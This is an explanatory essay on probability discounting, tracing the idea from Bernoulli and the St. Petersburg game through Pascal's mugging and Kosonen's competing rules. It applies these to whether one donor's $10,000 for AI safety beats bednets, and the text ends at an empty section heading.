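# Probability discounting thresholds and the value of one person's AI safety work

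## Why some people ignore very small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero when making a decision. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 to deal with a gambling puzzle. Philosophers have returned to it since, mostly in cases where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. The idea matters for AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the case for that work rests on the possibility of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Averting one would be enormously valuable, but any single donor or researcher has only a very small chance of doing so. Someone who ignores very small probabilities may have to ignore that chance, and with it the main reason for donating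 or doing the work.

### Expected value

The standard way to compare risky options is by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Kosonen illustrates this in *Expected Value Fanaticism* with two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of B is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, compared with one for A, so a donor who maximises expected value gives to B, even though the money will probably save nobody.

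Many people can accept that, partly because B tends to save more people when the choice comes up often. If a thousand donors each face it separately and all choose B, they will almost certainly save more people in total than if they had all chosen A. But this argument weakens as the probability shrinks. Kosonen's Charity Z offers a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected value is again 10 lives, so it also beats Charity A. Yet a thousand donors to Charity Z would almost certainly save nobody, and a thousand people whom Charity A could have saved would die. Kosonen (2022) argues in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that in cases like this the appeal to the long run counts against maximising expected value.

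Bernoulli came across the problem in a game. In September 1713 he described it to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, in one of the letters collected in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). His version used a die. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified it in 1728 to a coin that someone tosses until it lands heads. The player receives one coin if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The probabilities halve as the prizes double, so every possible length of game adds the same amount to the expected value:

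½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum has no limit, so a player who maximises expected winnings should pay any finite price to play. Cramer remarked that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. The player wins more than 20 only if the first five tosses all land tails, a 1 in 32 chance.

Cramer's own explanation was that extra money loses its value to people who already have a great deal of it. If sums above 2²⁴ coins (almost 17 million) bring no more pleasure than 2²⁴ coins do, the game is worth only 13 coins. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a more general solution of the same kind in 1738. Utah State University's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the game's name to his memoir. The solution works well for money but does not obviously carry over to other prizes. Kosonen suggests replacing the coins with something that may not lose value as it accumulates, such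 as days of life. In that case, the game's expected value is infinite again.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The St. Petersburg game needs infinitely many possible outcomes, but a more recent puzzle needs only one very large one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, introduced it in a blog post. Its name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a chance of infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels. The stranger's number has one more arrow, which makes it too large for any useful comparison.

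Yudkowsky chose this notation because it can describe a gigantic number in a few symbols. In the usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, so the stakes of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that such threats could override everything else in the calculations of an AI system that reasoned strictly in this way.

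*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal finds the larger promise much harder to believe. The mugger then claims he can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has this power and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, so Pascal would give up one day for an expected 100. He can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

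One reply is that Pascal should keep lowering his probability each time the mugger raises the promise, as he did at first. Kosonen's thesis cites the philosopher Baumann, who argues that the probability should fall faster than the promise rises. If that held for promises of every size, the mugging would fail. But Pascal would have to cut his probability enough to offset any number the mugger can name, and Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions is a reason to doubt that ordinary ways of assigning probabilities produce cuts that steep.

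Pascal also cannot dismiss the mugger's story as impossible. On the standard Bayesian account of how evidence should change beliefs, a probability that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. Kosonen imagines the mugger taking Pascal to the Seventh Dimension, where the magic supposedly happens. Pascal should then take the offer more seriously than before, which he could not do if he had started at zero.

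Pascal has run into fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some sufficiently large good at any probability above zero, however tiny. More formally, for any finite value u and any probability q above zero, there is some value U large enough that a probability q of getting U, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting u for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and places no upper limit on value has to accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever U is greater than u/q. If u is one life and q is 10⁻²⁶, a prize of more than 10²⁶ lives is enough. The same reasoning applies to harms, so a tiny chance of something sufficiently terrible is worse than any certain, finite harm.

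Most people find this hard to believe, although philosophers have made serious arguments for it. One way to avoid it is to put a ceiling on value, so that past some point extra lives or happy days add almost nothing. Kosonen objects that a ceiling has strange ethical implications: for some very large number of lives, saving that many for certain would be better than almost certainly saving any larger number.

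### Counting small chances as nothing

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed adjusting the probabilities rather than the value of the prizes. In February 1714 he wrote to Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they add a great deal to the expectation. Cramer's later explanation, that a second fortune would bring little extra pleasure, did not persuade him. He answered in 1728 that people refuse to pay 20 coins for the game because they see that they will very probably lose money, so they treat that loss as certain and the big win as impossible.

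If a player counts every probability of 1/32 or less as zero, the prizes of 16 coins and above drop out, and the game is worth ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins. In a letter of 1732, Bernoulli kept the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1/32, and got 2½ coins. Either answer is far more believable than an infinite one. The two answers differ only because of where the cutoff falls, and Bernoulli admitted that he knew of no exact place to put it.

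A person's discounting threshold, written t, is the probability below which they ignore a possibility. If Pascal's threshold is above 1 in 10 quadrillion, he treats the mugger's promise as worthless and keeps his wallet. The mugger can't change his mind by promising more, unless the bigger promise makes the story more probable. Pascal still believes the mugger might be telling the truth, but he gives that possibility no weight in his decision. If he later sees good evidence of magic, the possibility can become probable enough to pass the threshold, and he will weigh it again.

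Ignoring very small probabilities seems sensible when dealing with a mugger, but it is less comfortable when the stakes are real. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) moves the story to a present-day pub and removes the magic. A stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secretive organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. The brewery that makes one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on, so buying the stranger a pint might save humanity. The story is absurd, but diseases and vaccines exist, and humanity has a future to lose. A person who gives money to prevent an existential catastrophe also pays a modest, certain cost for a small chance of protecting that future, but on much better evidence than the stranger's word.

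### Shivani's choice

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill invented a donor, Shivani, who faces the choice in its simplest form. In an early draft of their paper on longtermism, she has $10,000 and wants to spend it in whatever way would most improve the world. She appears again in the published working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Kosonen later used the example to test whether that argument survives probability discounting.

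Shivani could spend her $10,000 on insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions. These save a life for about $4,000 on average, so she would save about 2.5 lives. Or she could give the money to AI safety, where it would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe this century by about 1 in 10 billion.

That last figure is easy to confuse with two much larger ones. The table gives Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of all three. They meant the first two as cautious lower bounds.

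| Quantity | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, p | The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, whatever one person does | At least 1 in 1,000 |
| Reduction by a whole field | How far $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower that chance | At least 1 in 100,000 |
| Difference-making probability, d | The chance that a catastrophe is averted because of Shivani's $10,000 and would otherwise have happened | About 1 in 10 billion |

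Kosonen illustrates the difference between p and d by dividing the possible futures into three groups. In the first, which has a probability of about 0.001, AI causes a catastrophe whether or not Shivani donates to AI safety. In the second, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, AI causes a catastrophe unless she donates. In the third, which takes up nearly all the remaining 0.999, no AI catastrophe happens either way. Her donation affects whether a catastrophe occurs only in the second group.

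People who argue about whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging often misunderstand each other because they are thinking of different rows of the table. Defenders who say the risk from AI is far from tiny are talking about p. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the catastrophe is too unlikely to matter, but it does not settle whether one gift matters. In the pub example, even if Pascal's descendant learned from reliable sources that the disease was real and had an even chance of ending humanity, the claim that a pint of ale could stop it would still be ridiculous.

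The opposite mistake is to conclude from the tiny size of d that AI safety as a whole is unlikely to succeed. A 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe is very different from a 1 in 10 billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the probabilities may be troublingly small for an individual donor, but see no such problem for society as a whole. Kosonen also separates the two worries in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. She quickly dismisses the argument that existential risks are too improbable to count. The argument that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to count seems to her the strongest of the three objections from small probabilities that she considers.

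Shivani's chance is also a million times larger than the one Pascal gave his mugger, and it comes from rough estimates of what research can achieve. It is still very small, and is worth considering only because so many people could live in the future. Taking account of natural risks alone, humanity can expect to last another 87,000 years. With 11 billion people alive at a time and lifespans of 80 years, about 12 trillion people are still to come. A one-in-10-billion chance of saving them is worth 1,200 lives in expectation, against 2.5 from the bednets. On those assumptions, a donor who maximises expected value gives to AI safety, and would do so even if the expected number of future people were only a little above 25 billion. Yet in all but about one case in 10 billion, the gift makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and the two or three people the nets would have saved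 die. If Shivani follows a rule that ignores small probabilities, must she ignore the AI safety option?

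## Which small probabilities a rule ignores: outcomes, tails or differences

Whether Shivani must ignore the AI safety option depends on which probability she compares with her threshold. She could use p, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, or d, the probability that her gift prevents one. Philosophers who recommend probability discounting have not settled on an exact rule, so Kosonen works out the possible versions in a chapter of her thesis. Pascal keeps his wallet under most of these versions, but Shivani can reach opposite conclusions depending on which one she uses.

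As before, p is 1 in 1,000 and d is 1 in 10 billion. Suppose Shivani's threshold, t, is 1 in 10,000, a figure the French naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. Then p is ten times her threshold, and d is a millionth of it.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, is to ignore each outcome whose own probability is below t. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so they need scaling up. In effect, a person who follows the rule assumes that one of the remaining outcomes will happen and works out the expected value on that assumption:

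naive value of an act = Σ P(o) × v(o) ÷ Σ P(o), counting only outcomes with P(o) ≥ t

Here P(o) is the probability of an outcome o, and v(o) is its value. In the St. Petersburg game, the prizes that Nicolaus Bernoulli kept have a total probability of 31/32, so scaling their probabilities up to sum to 1 raises his value for the game from 2½ coins to about 2.58.

If "an AI catastrophe this century" counts as a single outcome, Shivani does not ignore it, because 1 in 1,000 is above her threshold. Her gift still saves about 1,200 lives in expectation by lowering that probability by d. But the result is strange when p is very close to t. Suppose p were exactly 1 in 10,000, just high enough to count. Her gift would lower it to just below the threshold, where she would ignore it. She would therefore credit her $10,000 with removing the entire risk, and value the gift at 1.2 billion lives instead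 of 1,200.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Shivani might list a catastrophe on 4 January 2055 separately from one on 5 January. If every day of the century is equally dangerous, each day's share of p is about 1 in 37 million, so she ignores all of them. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, each day's share would be about 1 in 73,000, and Shivani would plan as though humanity were certain to survive. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. If people describe outcomes in enough detail, every outcome has a negligible probability.

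Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that any threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as someone's certain death, or be unusable by people with ordinary limits on what they can know and work out.

One possible solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if the person choosing prefers one to the other. This stops Shivani from splitting outcomes by details she does not care about, but she does care about the date of a catastrophe. An extra day of human life has some value, so extinction on 15 February and extinction on 16 February are still different outcomes. Kosonen points out that the rule could then ignore all of the risk of extinction, however high the total, which she calls absurd.

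Lowering the threshold does not always help either. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone who will receive a random length of extra happy life, between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so any threshold above zero would require ignoring every possible outcome, which no one can do.

### Trimming the best and worst

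Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting, although they do not think it works in the end. Imagine a line from 0 to 1. Arrange everything that an act might lead to along it, from worst to best, so that each outcome takes up a length equal to its probability. Then cut a length t from each end and take the average value of the rest. If Q(s) is the value of the outcome at point s on the line, the formula is:

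tail-discounted value of an act = 1/(1 − 2t) × ∫ Q(s) ds, from s = t to s = 1 − t

Dividing by 1 − 2t makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again. If two acts tie, the one with the higher ordinary expected value wins.

Describing the outcomes in more detail does not change the answer. Shivani can divide the part of the line that represents AI catastrophes into days or minutes without moving any of it closer to the end. When an outcome lies across the cut, Beckstead and Thomas put part of it in the tail and keep the rest. This prevents the sudden jump from 1,200 lives to 1.2 billion.

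Now suppose that an AI catastrophe is the worst thing that could happen. If Shivani does nothing, it takes up the first 0.001 of the line. Trimming removes 0.0001 of that and leaves 0.0009, which she then divides by 0.9998. Her gift shortens the catastrophe's stretch by d:

- Probability after trimming, if she does nothing: (p − t)/(1 − 2t) ≈ 0.00090018
- Probability after trimming, if she gives: (p − d − t)/(1 − 2t)
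- Reduction due to the gift: d/(1 − 2t) ≈ 1.0002 × 10⁻¹⁰

Trimming removes a tenth of the catastrophe's probability but none of the reduction from Shivani's gift, and the rescaling makes that reduction 0.02% larger. She never compares d with the threshold. She would still count d if it were a thousand times smaller, as long as the catastrophe extends past the cut.

If p were low enough, say 1 in 100,000, and nothing worse could happen, the catastrophe would fall entirely within the worst 1 in 10,000, which the rule ignores. The gift would then be worth nothing. But if worse things could happen, they would fill the bottom of the line and push the catastrophe towards the middle. If their total probability is w, the catastrophe runs from w to w + p, and the rule counts some of it as long as w + p is greater than t.

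| Chance of something worse, w | Chance of catastrophe, p | Chance of catastrophe after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,111 |
| None | 1 in 100,000 | Zero |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Just over 1 in 100,000 |

Kosonen thinks the last row is realistic for human extinction. The world may contain more suffering than happiness, especially if animals count, and it may stay that way for a very long time. Such a future would be worse than early extinction. Under tail discounting, anyone who gives this future a probability above 1 in 10,000 must take near-term extinction into account, however improbable extinction is. This possibility also makes preventing extinction less valuable, since some of the futures Shivani might save would be bad.

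Tail discounting limits how large a future Shivani can count, because it ignores the best outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that people settle other planets and that this leads to 10²⁴ future lives, the number Greaves and MacAskill expect on their main estimate. That chance adds 10¹⁹ lives to the expected size of the future, about 800,000 times the 12 trillion expected on Earth. Shivani's gift would be worth about a billion lives if she counted space settlement, but tail discounting excludes it because it lies entirely within the best 1 in 10,000. If the chance of settlement were 1 in 1,000, tail discounting would remove only a tenth of that probability.

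Kosonen argues that AI safety can do more good than the bednets without these spectacular futures. With the same population and individual lifespan as before, and counting only lives more than a century from now, humanity's expected lifespan needs to be only 265 years. It would need to be about 900,000 years for pandemic prevention and 600 million for asteroid detection, where she estimates that $10,000 buys a much smaller reduction in risk. Trimming has little effect on the value of an ordinary future on Earth. If humanity can expect to last 87,000 years and faces the same risk of extinction every year, the best 1 in 10,000 futures are those longer than about 800,000 years. Removing them shortens the average by only about 0.1%, so the gift is still worth roughly 1,200 lives.

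### Ignoring the chance of making a difference

Shivani may have adopted a threshold because she doesn't want to spend her money on something that will almost certainly achieve nothing. If so, tail discounting does not address her concern, but baseline state discounting does. Under this rule, she compares each act with doing nothing and ignores improbable states of the world. A state, in this sense, is a group of possibilities in which the comparison comes out the same way. She scores the act by its average advantage over doing nothing in the states that remain:

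baseline value of act A = Σ P(s) × [v(A, s) − v(N, s)] ÷ Σ P(s), counting only states with P(s) ≥ t

N stands for doing nothing, and v(A, s) is the value of A's outcome in state s. For a gift to AI safety, the states are Kosonen's three groups of possible futures.

| State | Probability | If Shivani gives | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe either way | p − d, just under 0.001 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
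| Her gift decides | d, or 1 in 10 billion | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| No catastrophe either way | 1 − p, or 0.999 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The middle state's probability is far below the threshold, so Shivani deletes that state. In the other two, giving leads to the same result as doing nothing, so the gift scores zero. Kosonen treats the bednets as certain to save lives, so they have only one state and keep their full value of 2.5 lives. Shivani therefore buys bednets.

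A larger future would not change her decision, because the extra lives would matter only in the state she has deleted. A higher p would not change it either, unless d also rose. Her gift would have to be a million times larger, about $10 billion at the same rate of return, for d to reach the threshold. Alternatively, she would need a reason to count her gift together with other people's.

Two donors can therefore share the same estimates and threshold and still disagree. A donor who uses tail discounting checks, roughly, whether p is large enough to count, while one who uses baseline state discounting checks whether d is. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than people think might persuade the first donor to give, but the second needs evidence that the money is likely to make a difference.

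Shivani could also compare her options directly with each other instead of with doing nothing. Kosonen shows that this can send her round in circles. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, that Shivani's threshold is 2%, and that she has three options:

- A "pure" AI safety gift lowers the risk to 3%.
- A "mixed" gift lowers the risk to 4% and saves one life now.
- Bednets save two lives now.

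The pure gift beats the bednets, because a difference of two percentage points is just large enough to count. The bednets beat the mixed gift, because a difference of one point does not count and two lives are better than one. But the mixed gift beats the pure gift, because the risks again differ by only one point and the mixed gift saves a life. So whichever option she picks, she prefers another. If she compares each option with doing nothing, her preferences no longer form a cycle, and she ranks the pure gift first, then the bednets, then the mixed gift.

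### How finely to divide the states

The three-state table treats every AI catastrophe as the same, and Kosonen asks why Shivani should divide the possibilities that way. Catastrophes could happen in many ways and at many times, and some would destroy more value than others, so a more detailed table would give each its own row. Deciding how finely to divide the states is the state individuation problem, and it matters most for acts that have a good chance of making a difference. For example, a government programme might have a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, spread evenly over 2,000 kinds of catastrophe that differ slightly in value. The programme would then have a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe of any given kind. Under baseline state discounting with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the government would ignore all of these chances and treat the programme as useless.

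In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) illustrates the problem with two military commanders, Boris and Doris. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Both commanders ignore risks below 0.3%. Boris must consider the 0.4% risk, so he must not fire. Doris faces two separate risks of 0.2% and ignores both, so she may fire.

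The two commanders really do face different possibilities, so telling Doris to describe her situation properly does not help. Tail discounting handles this case better. Each commander ignores the worst outcomes up to a total probability of 0.3%, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of killing civilians that both must take into account.

Another approach is to stop using probability to decide what to ignore. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* suggests that people may ignore sufficiently abnormal states, meaning states that would need much more explanation than their absence would. Abnormality does not add up as probabilities do. Dividing a possibility into pieces leaves at least one piece exactly as abnormal as the whole, so if the possibility counted before, at least that piece still counts.

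It is less clear what Smith's rule implies for Shivani. He thinks a driver may ignore the chance that a trip to the shops starts a nuclear war, because explaining how that happened would take a remarkable story. A lottery win is extremely improbable but needs no such story, and a gift that happens to pay for a crucial piece of research could be similar. In any case, Smith allows people to ignore abnormal possibilities but doesn't require it, so Shivani could still choose to count them.

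### Two space programmes

Baseline state discounting also conflicts with statewise dominance, the very plausible principle that one act is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Naive discounting obviously violates this principle. A free lottery ticket with a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $1 million can leave its owner better off but not worse off, yet a naive discounter with Shivani's threshold would consider it no better than having no ticket.

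Smith considers two replies to objections of this kind. One is to accept the result, because if people may ignore a state, they may also treat two acts that differ only in that state as equally good. The other is to break ties by ordinary expected value, which favors taking the free ticket. Beckstead and Thomas object that tie-breaking gives implausible results when one act almost dominates another. If the ticket cost one cent, there would be no tie to break, and the person would turn down a bet worth about $10 on average.

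Tie-breaking fully protects statewise dominance in Smith's theory because people ignore the same states for every act. Under baseline state discounting, the ignored states can vary from act to act. Kosonen uses an example of two space programmes to show what can go wrong. Humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and either programme might extend that. Whether each programme succeeds depends on which of four events happens.

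| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| E2 | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| E3 | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| E4 | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is at least as good in every case, and it gives humanity three billion more years if E2 happens. The threshold here is just above 2%, which is far too high to be realistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

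Compared with doing nothing, Programme 1 has a 3% chance of adding one billion years and a 2% chance of adding four billion. The 2% chance is below the threshold, so the rule ignores it. The average gain in the remaining states is 0.03 ÷ 0.98 billion years, or about 31 million. Programme 2 has a 4% chance of adding one billion years and a 1% chance of adding four billion. The rule ignores the 1% chance, and the average gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.99 billion years, or about 40 million. So the rule favours Programme 2, even though Programme 2 cannot turn out better than Programme 1 and might turn out much worse.

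The mistake comes from how the rule treats E2. Programme 1 does so well in E2 that the rule groups it with E3, in a state too improbable to count. Programme 2 does less well, so the rule groups E2 with E1, in a state that does count. The rule therefore credits Programme 2 for its smaller success in E2 but gives Programme 1 no credit for its larger one. A tie-breaking rule cannot correct this because there is no tie. A person could rule out every dominated option before applying the threshold. Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc, but some people may accept that to get more sensible answers.

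Tail discounting avoids the mistake. Both programmes have a 5% chance of giving humanity more than a billion years. Once the rule cuts off slightly more than the best 2%, each has just under a 3% chance of two billion years. The programmes therefore tie, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of Programme 1 because its ordinary expected value is higher.

### Trimming differences instead of outcomes

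Tail discounting is therefore the more coherent rule, but it may still not satisfy a person who wants to ignore tiny chances, because Pascal can accept it and lose his wallet anyway. Suppose he already believes there is a 1% chance of an afterlife at least as good as the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Tail discounting then does not trim away a reward of that size, so he must also count the 1 in 10 quadrillion that paying the mugger adds to his chance of getting it. He pays for the same reason that Shivani gives money to AI safety: the outcome is probable enough to count, so any change in its probability counts too.

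Kosonen describes a hybrid, baseline tail discounting, that deals with this objection. It compares an act with doing nothing in each state, orders the differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, and trims a probability of t from each end. Pascal has only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of gaining anything from the mugger, so that gain is trimmed whatever he believes about the afterlife, and he keeps his wallet.

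Trimming also eliminates the value of Shivani's AI safety gift. The gift makes an enormous difference with probability d and no difference otherwise, and d is smaller than t, so it scores zero. The bednets save 2.5 lives at every point on the line, so they still score 2.5. If d were above t, only the excess probability would count. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the difference, the gift would keep about half its value under the hybrid, but all of it under baseline state discounting.

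The hybrid avoids the problems that come from dividing states too finely. For the government programme with a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, the hybrid ignores only the best outcomes, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000, however many kinds of catastrophe there are. It also respects statewise dominance. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, its advantage over doing nothing is at least as large in every state, so trimming the same probability from each act's ranked differences cannot reverse the order of the two acts.

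However, the hybrid can conflict with a related principle, stochastic dominance, under which an act is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose that a disaster will leave between 1 and 100,000 survivors, with every number equally likely. Shivani can take a measure that costs one life in every case but one. In the case where only one person would have survived, 100,001 people survive instead. The possible results are now 1 to 99,999 survivors, or 100,001, all still equally likely. The measure has replaced a chance of 100,000 survivors with an equal chance of 100,001, so it is better by stochastic dominance. But its only gain has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so Shivani trims it away and refuses the measure because she considers only the loss of one life.

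Some people will think she is right to refuse, because the measure almost certainly leaves one fewer person alive. They care about the difference an act makes, so the hybrid is a more natural rule for them than tail discounting. Whether AI safety is worth funding under the hybrid then depends on how low they set the threshold. If Shivani lowered hers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 billion, her gift would be worth about 1,080 lives under the hybrid instead of zero, and she would choose AI safety over the bednets.

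## Where the threshold is set

Since Shivani's choice can depend on her threshold, she needs a reason to pick one number over another. People have been proposing thresholds since the eighteenth century. Most gave reasons, but these vary as much as the numbers.

### The proposed numbers

Buffon explained his figure of 1 in 10,000 in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He looked for a danger that sensible people disregard, and settled on the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within 24 hours. The encyclopedia article *The St. Petersburg Paradox* puts the odds against this at 10,189 to 1, based on the mortality tables of the time. Such a man does not worry about dying that day, so Buffon concluded that people may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less.

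Buffon's threshold depends on his choice to measure the risk of death over a single day. Over a year, the same daily risk adds up to about 3.5%, and a man might well make a will because of it. The threshold also depends on what is at stake. Neugebauer reports in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Buffon set a higher threshold of 1 in 1,000 for gambles over money, because he thought people feel the fear of death more strongly than any other hope or fear. In a 1762 letter to Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli approved of the general idea but wanted a lower threshold of 1 in 100,000.

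The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set the threshold at 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. Condorcet thought this difference was too small to keep anyone awake at night. His figure is a closer match than Buffon's for Shivani's d, which is also a difference between two risks. Buffon's figure is the chance that something bad happens at all, so it is more like p.

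However, Condorcet may not have meant people to treat such probabilities as zero. According to Daston's *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (2007), in 1785 he calculated the number 0.999993 (one minus 1/144,768) to express the acceptable risk of a false conviction in a just society. A court can accept a risk without treating it as zero. Kosonen counts Condorcet among the supporters of probability discounting, but Neugebauer lists him among those who objected to treating small probabilities as zero.

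Modern regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to be of social concern or to justify spending resources on controlling it. According to *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, US agencies often use a threshold of 1 in 1 million added risk over a 70-year lifetime.

The threshold of 1 in 1 million began as a substitute for requiring zero residue. In 1962 US law began to allow cancer-causing drugs for farm animals if tests found no residue. Rodricks (2019) recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that chemists later became able to detect traces that earlier tests had missed, so the Food and Drug Administration needed a level of risk it could treat as negligible. Its 1977 rule on drug residues set the maximum risk at 1 in 1 million, which it called "of insignificant public health concern". For comparison, the rule put the average person's yearly risk of dying in a motor vehicle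 accident at about 1 in 4,000.

The figure then spread to other uses, and people forgot where it came from. For *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) telephoned officials who relied on the figure, and none could document its origin. One said, "My mind is a complete blank." The figure is also much stricter than it looks beside Buffon's, which is a daily risk. A risk of 1 in 1 million over 70 years is about 1 in 26 billion per day, roughly 2.6 million times smaller than the risk Buffon was willing to ignore.

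The lowest of the well-known thresholds comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton. His paper *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that they should ignore very small probabilities whatever the stakes. Kosonen gives Monton's own threshold as about 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, which Monton treats as negligible. The probability of 50 tails in a row is closer to 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, and that of 51 is about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion.

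| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A healthy man of 56 dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 |
| US regulators | 1 in 1 million | Added risk over a 70-year lifetime |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row |

Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's. Shivani's figure of 1 in 10 billion is far below the first three thresholds but 200,000 times Monton's.

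### What could make one number right

Buffon's argument starts from the probabilities people actually ignore. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* objects that this shows what they ought to ignore only if people's everyday reactions to risk are always rational. If behaviour settled the matter, the threshold might be much higher than any in the table. Neugebauer asked experimental subjects how much they would pay for versions of the St. Petersburg game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. They bid the same for all the versions that allowed more than six tails in a row, which suggests that they neglected prizes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. That may be sensible for a game with small prizes, but nobody would want a surgeon to neglect a 1% chance of killing the patient.

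Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, so people may have different thresholds, although some would be unreasonable. Kosonen finds this plausible for a person's own preferences but less so for ethics, where the question is which option is better. Suppose two donors agree about every probability and the value of every outcome, and both use baseline state discounting. One has a threshold of 1 in 1 billion and concludes that $10,000 does more good when spent on bednets, while the other has a threshold of 1 in 100 billion and concludes that it does more good in AI safety. If one gift really is better for the world, one of the donors is wrong, but they have no way to find out which if the threshold is subjective.

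Nicholas J. J. Smith, a different philosopher from the Martin Smith who would ignore abnormal states, defends thresholds in a 2014 paper. Decision theory tells people to ignore outcomes whose probability is exactly zero. He argues that no such norm can require infinite precision, so there must be some tolerance around zero. In his view, every decision has some small probability ε below which a person may ignore outcomes without being irrational. He does not propose a universal value for ε, because the right tolerance may vary between decisions. This flexibility is useful in cases like a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, all equally likely. Under any of the thresholds in the table, a person would have to ignore every one of them.

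Smith's conclusion is weaker than Monton's in two ways that matter to Shivani. First, it permits people to ignore small probabilities but does not require them to. As *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, someone could accept Smith's principle and still pay a fortune to play the game. Shivani could likewise accept it and give to AI safety. Second, the argument shows only that the tolerance, ε, is greater than zero. A tolerance of 1 in 10³⁰ would satisfy it and would not affect the case for her gift. Smith allows a tolerance because the extra precision never matters in practice, but rounding Shivani's d down to zero removes 1,200 expected lives from the comparison. It would take a further argument to show that 1 in 10 billion falls within the tolerance.

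### Chances just above the line

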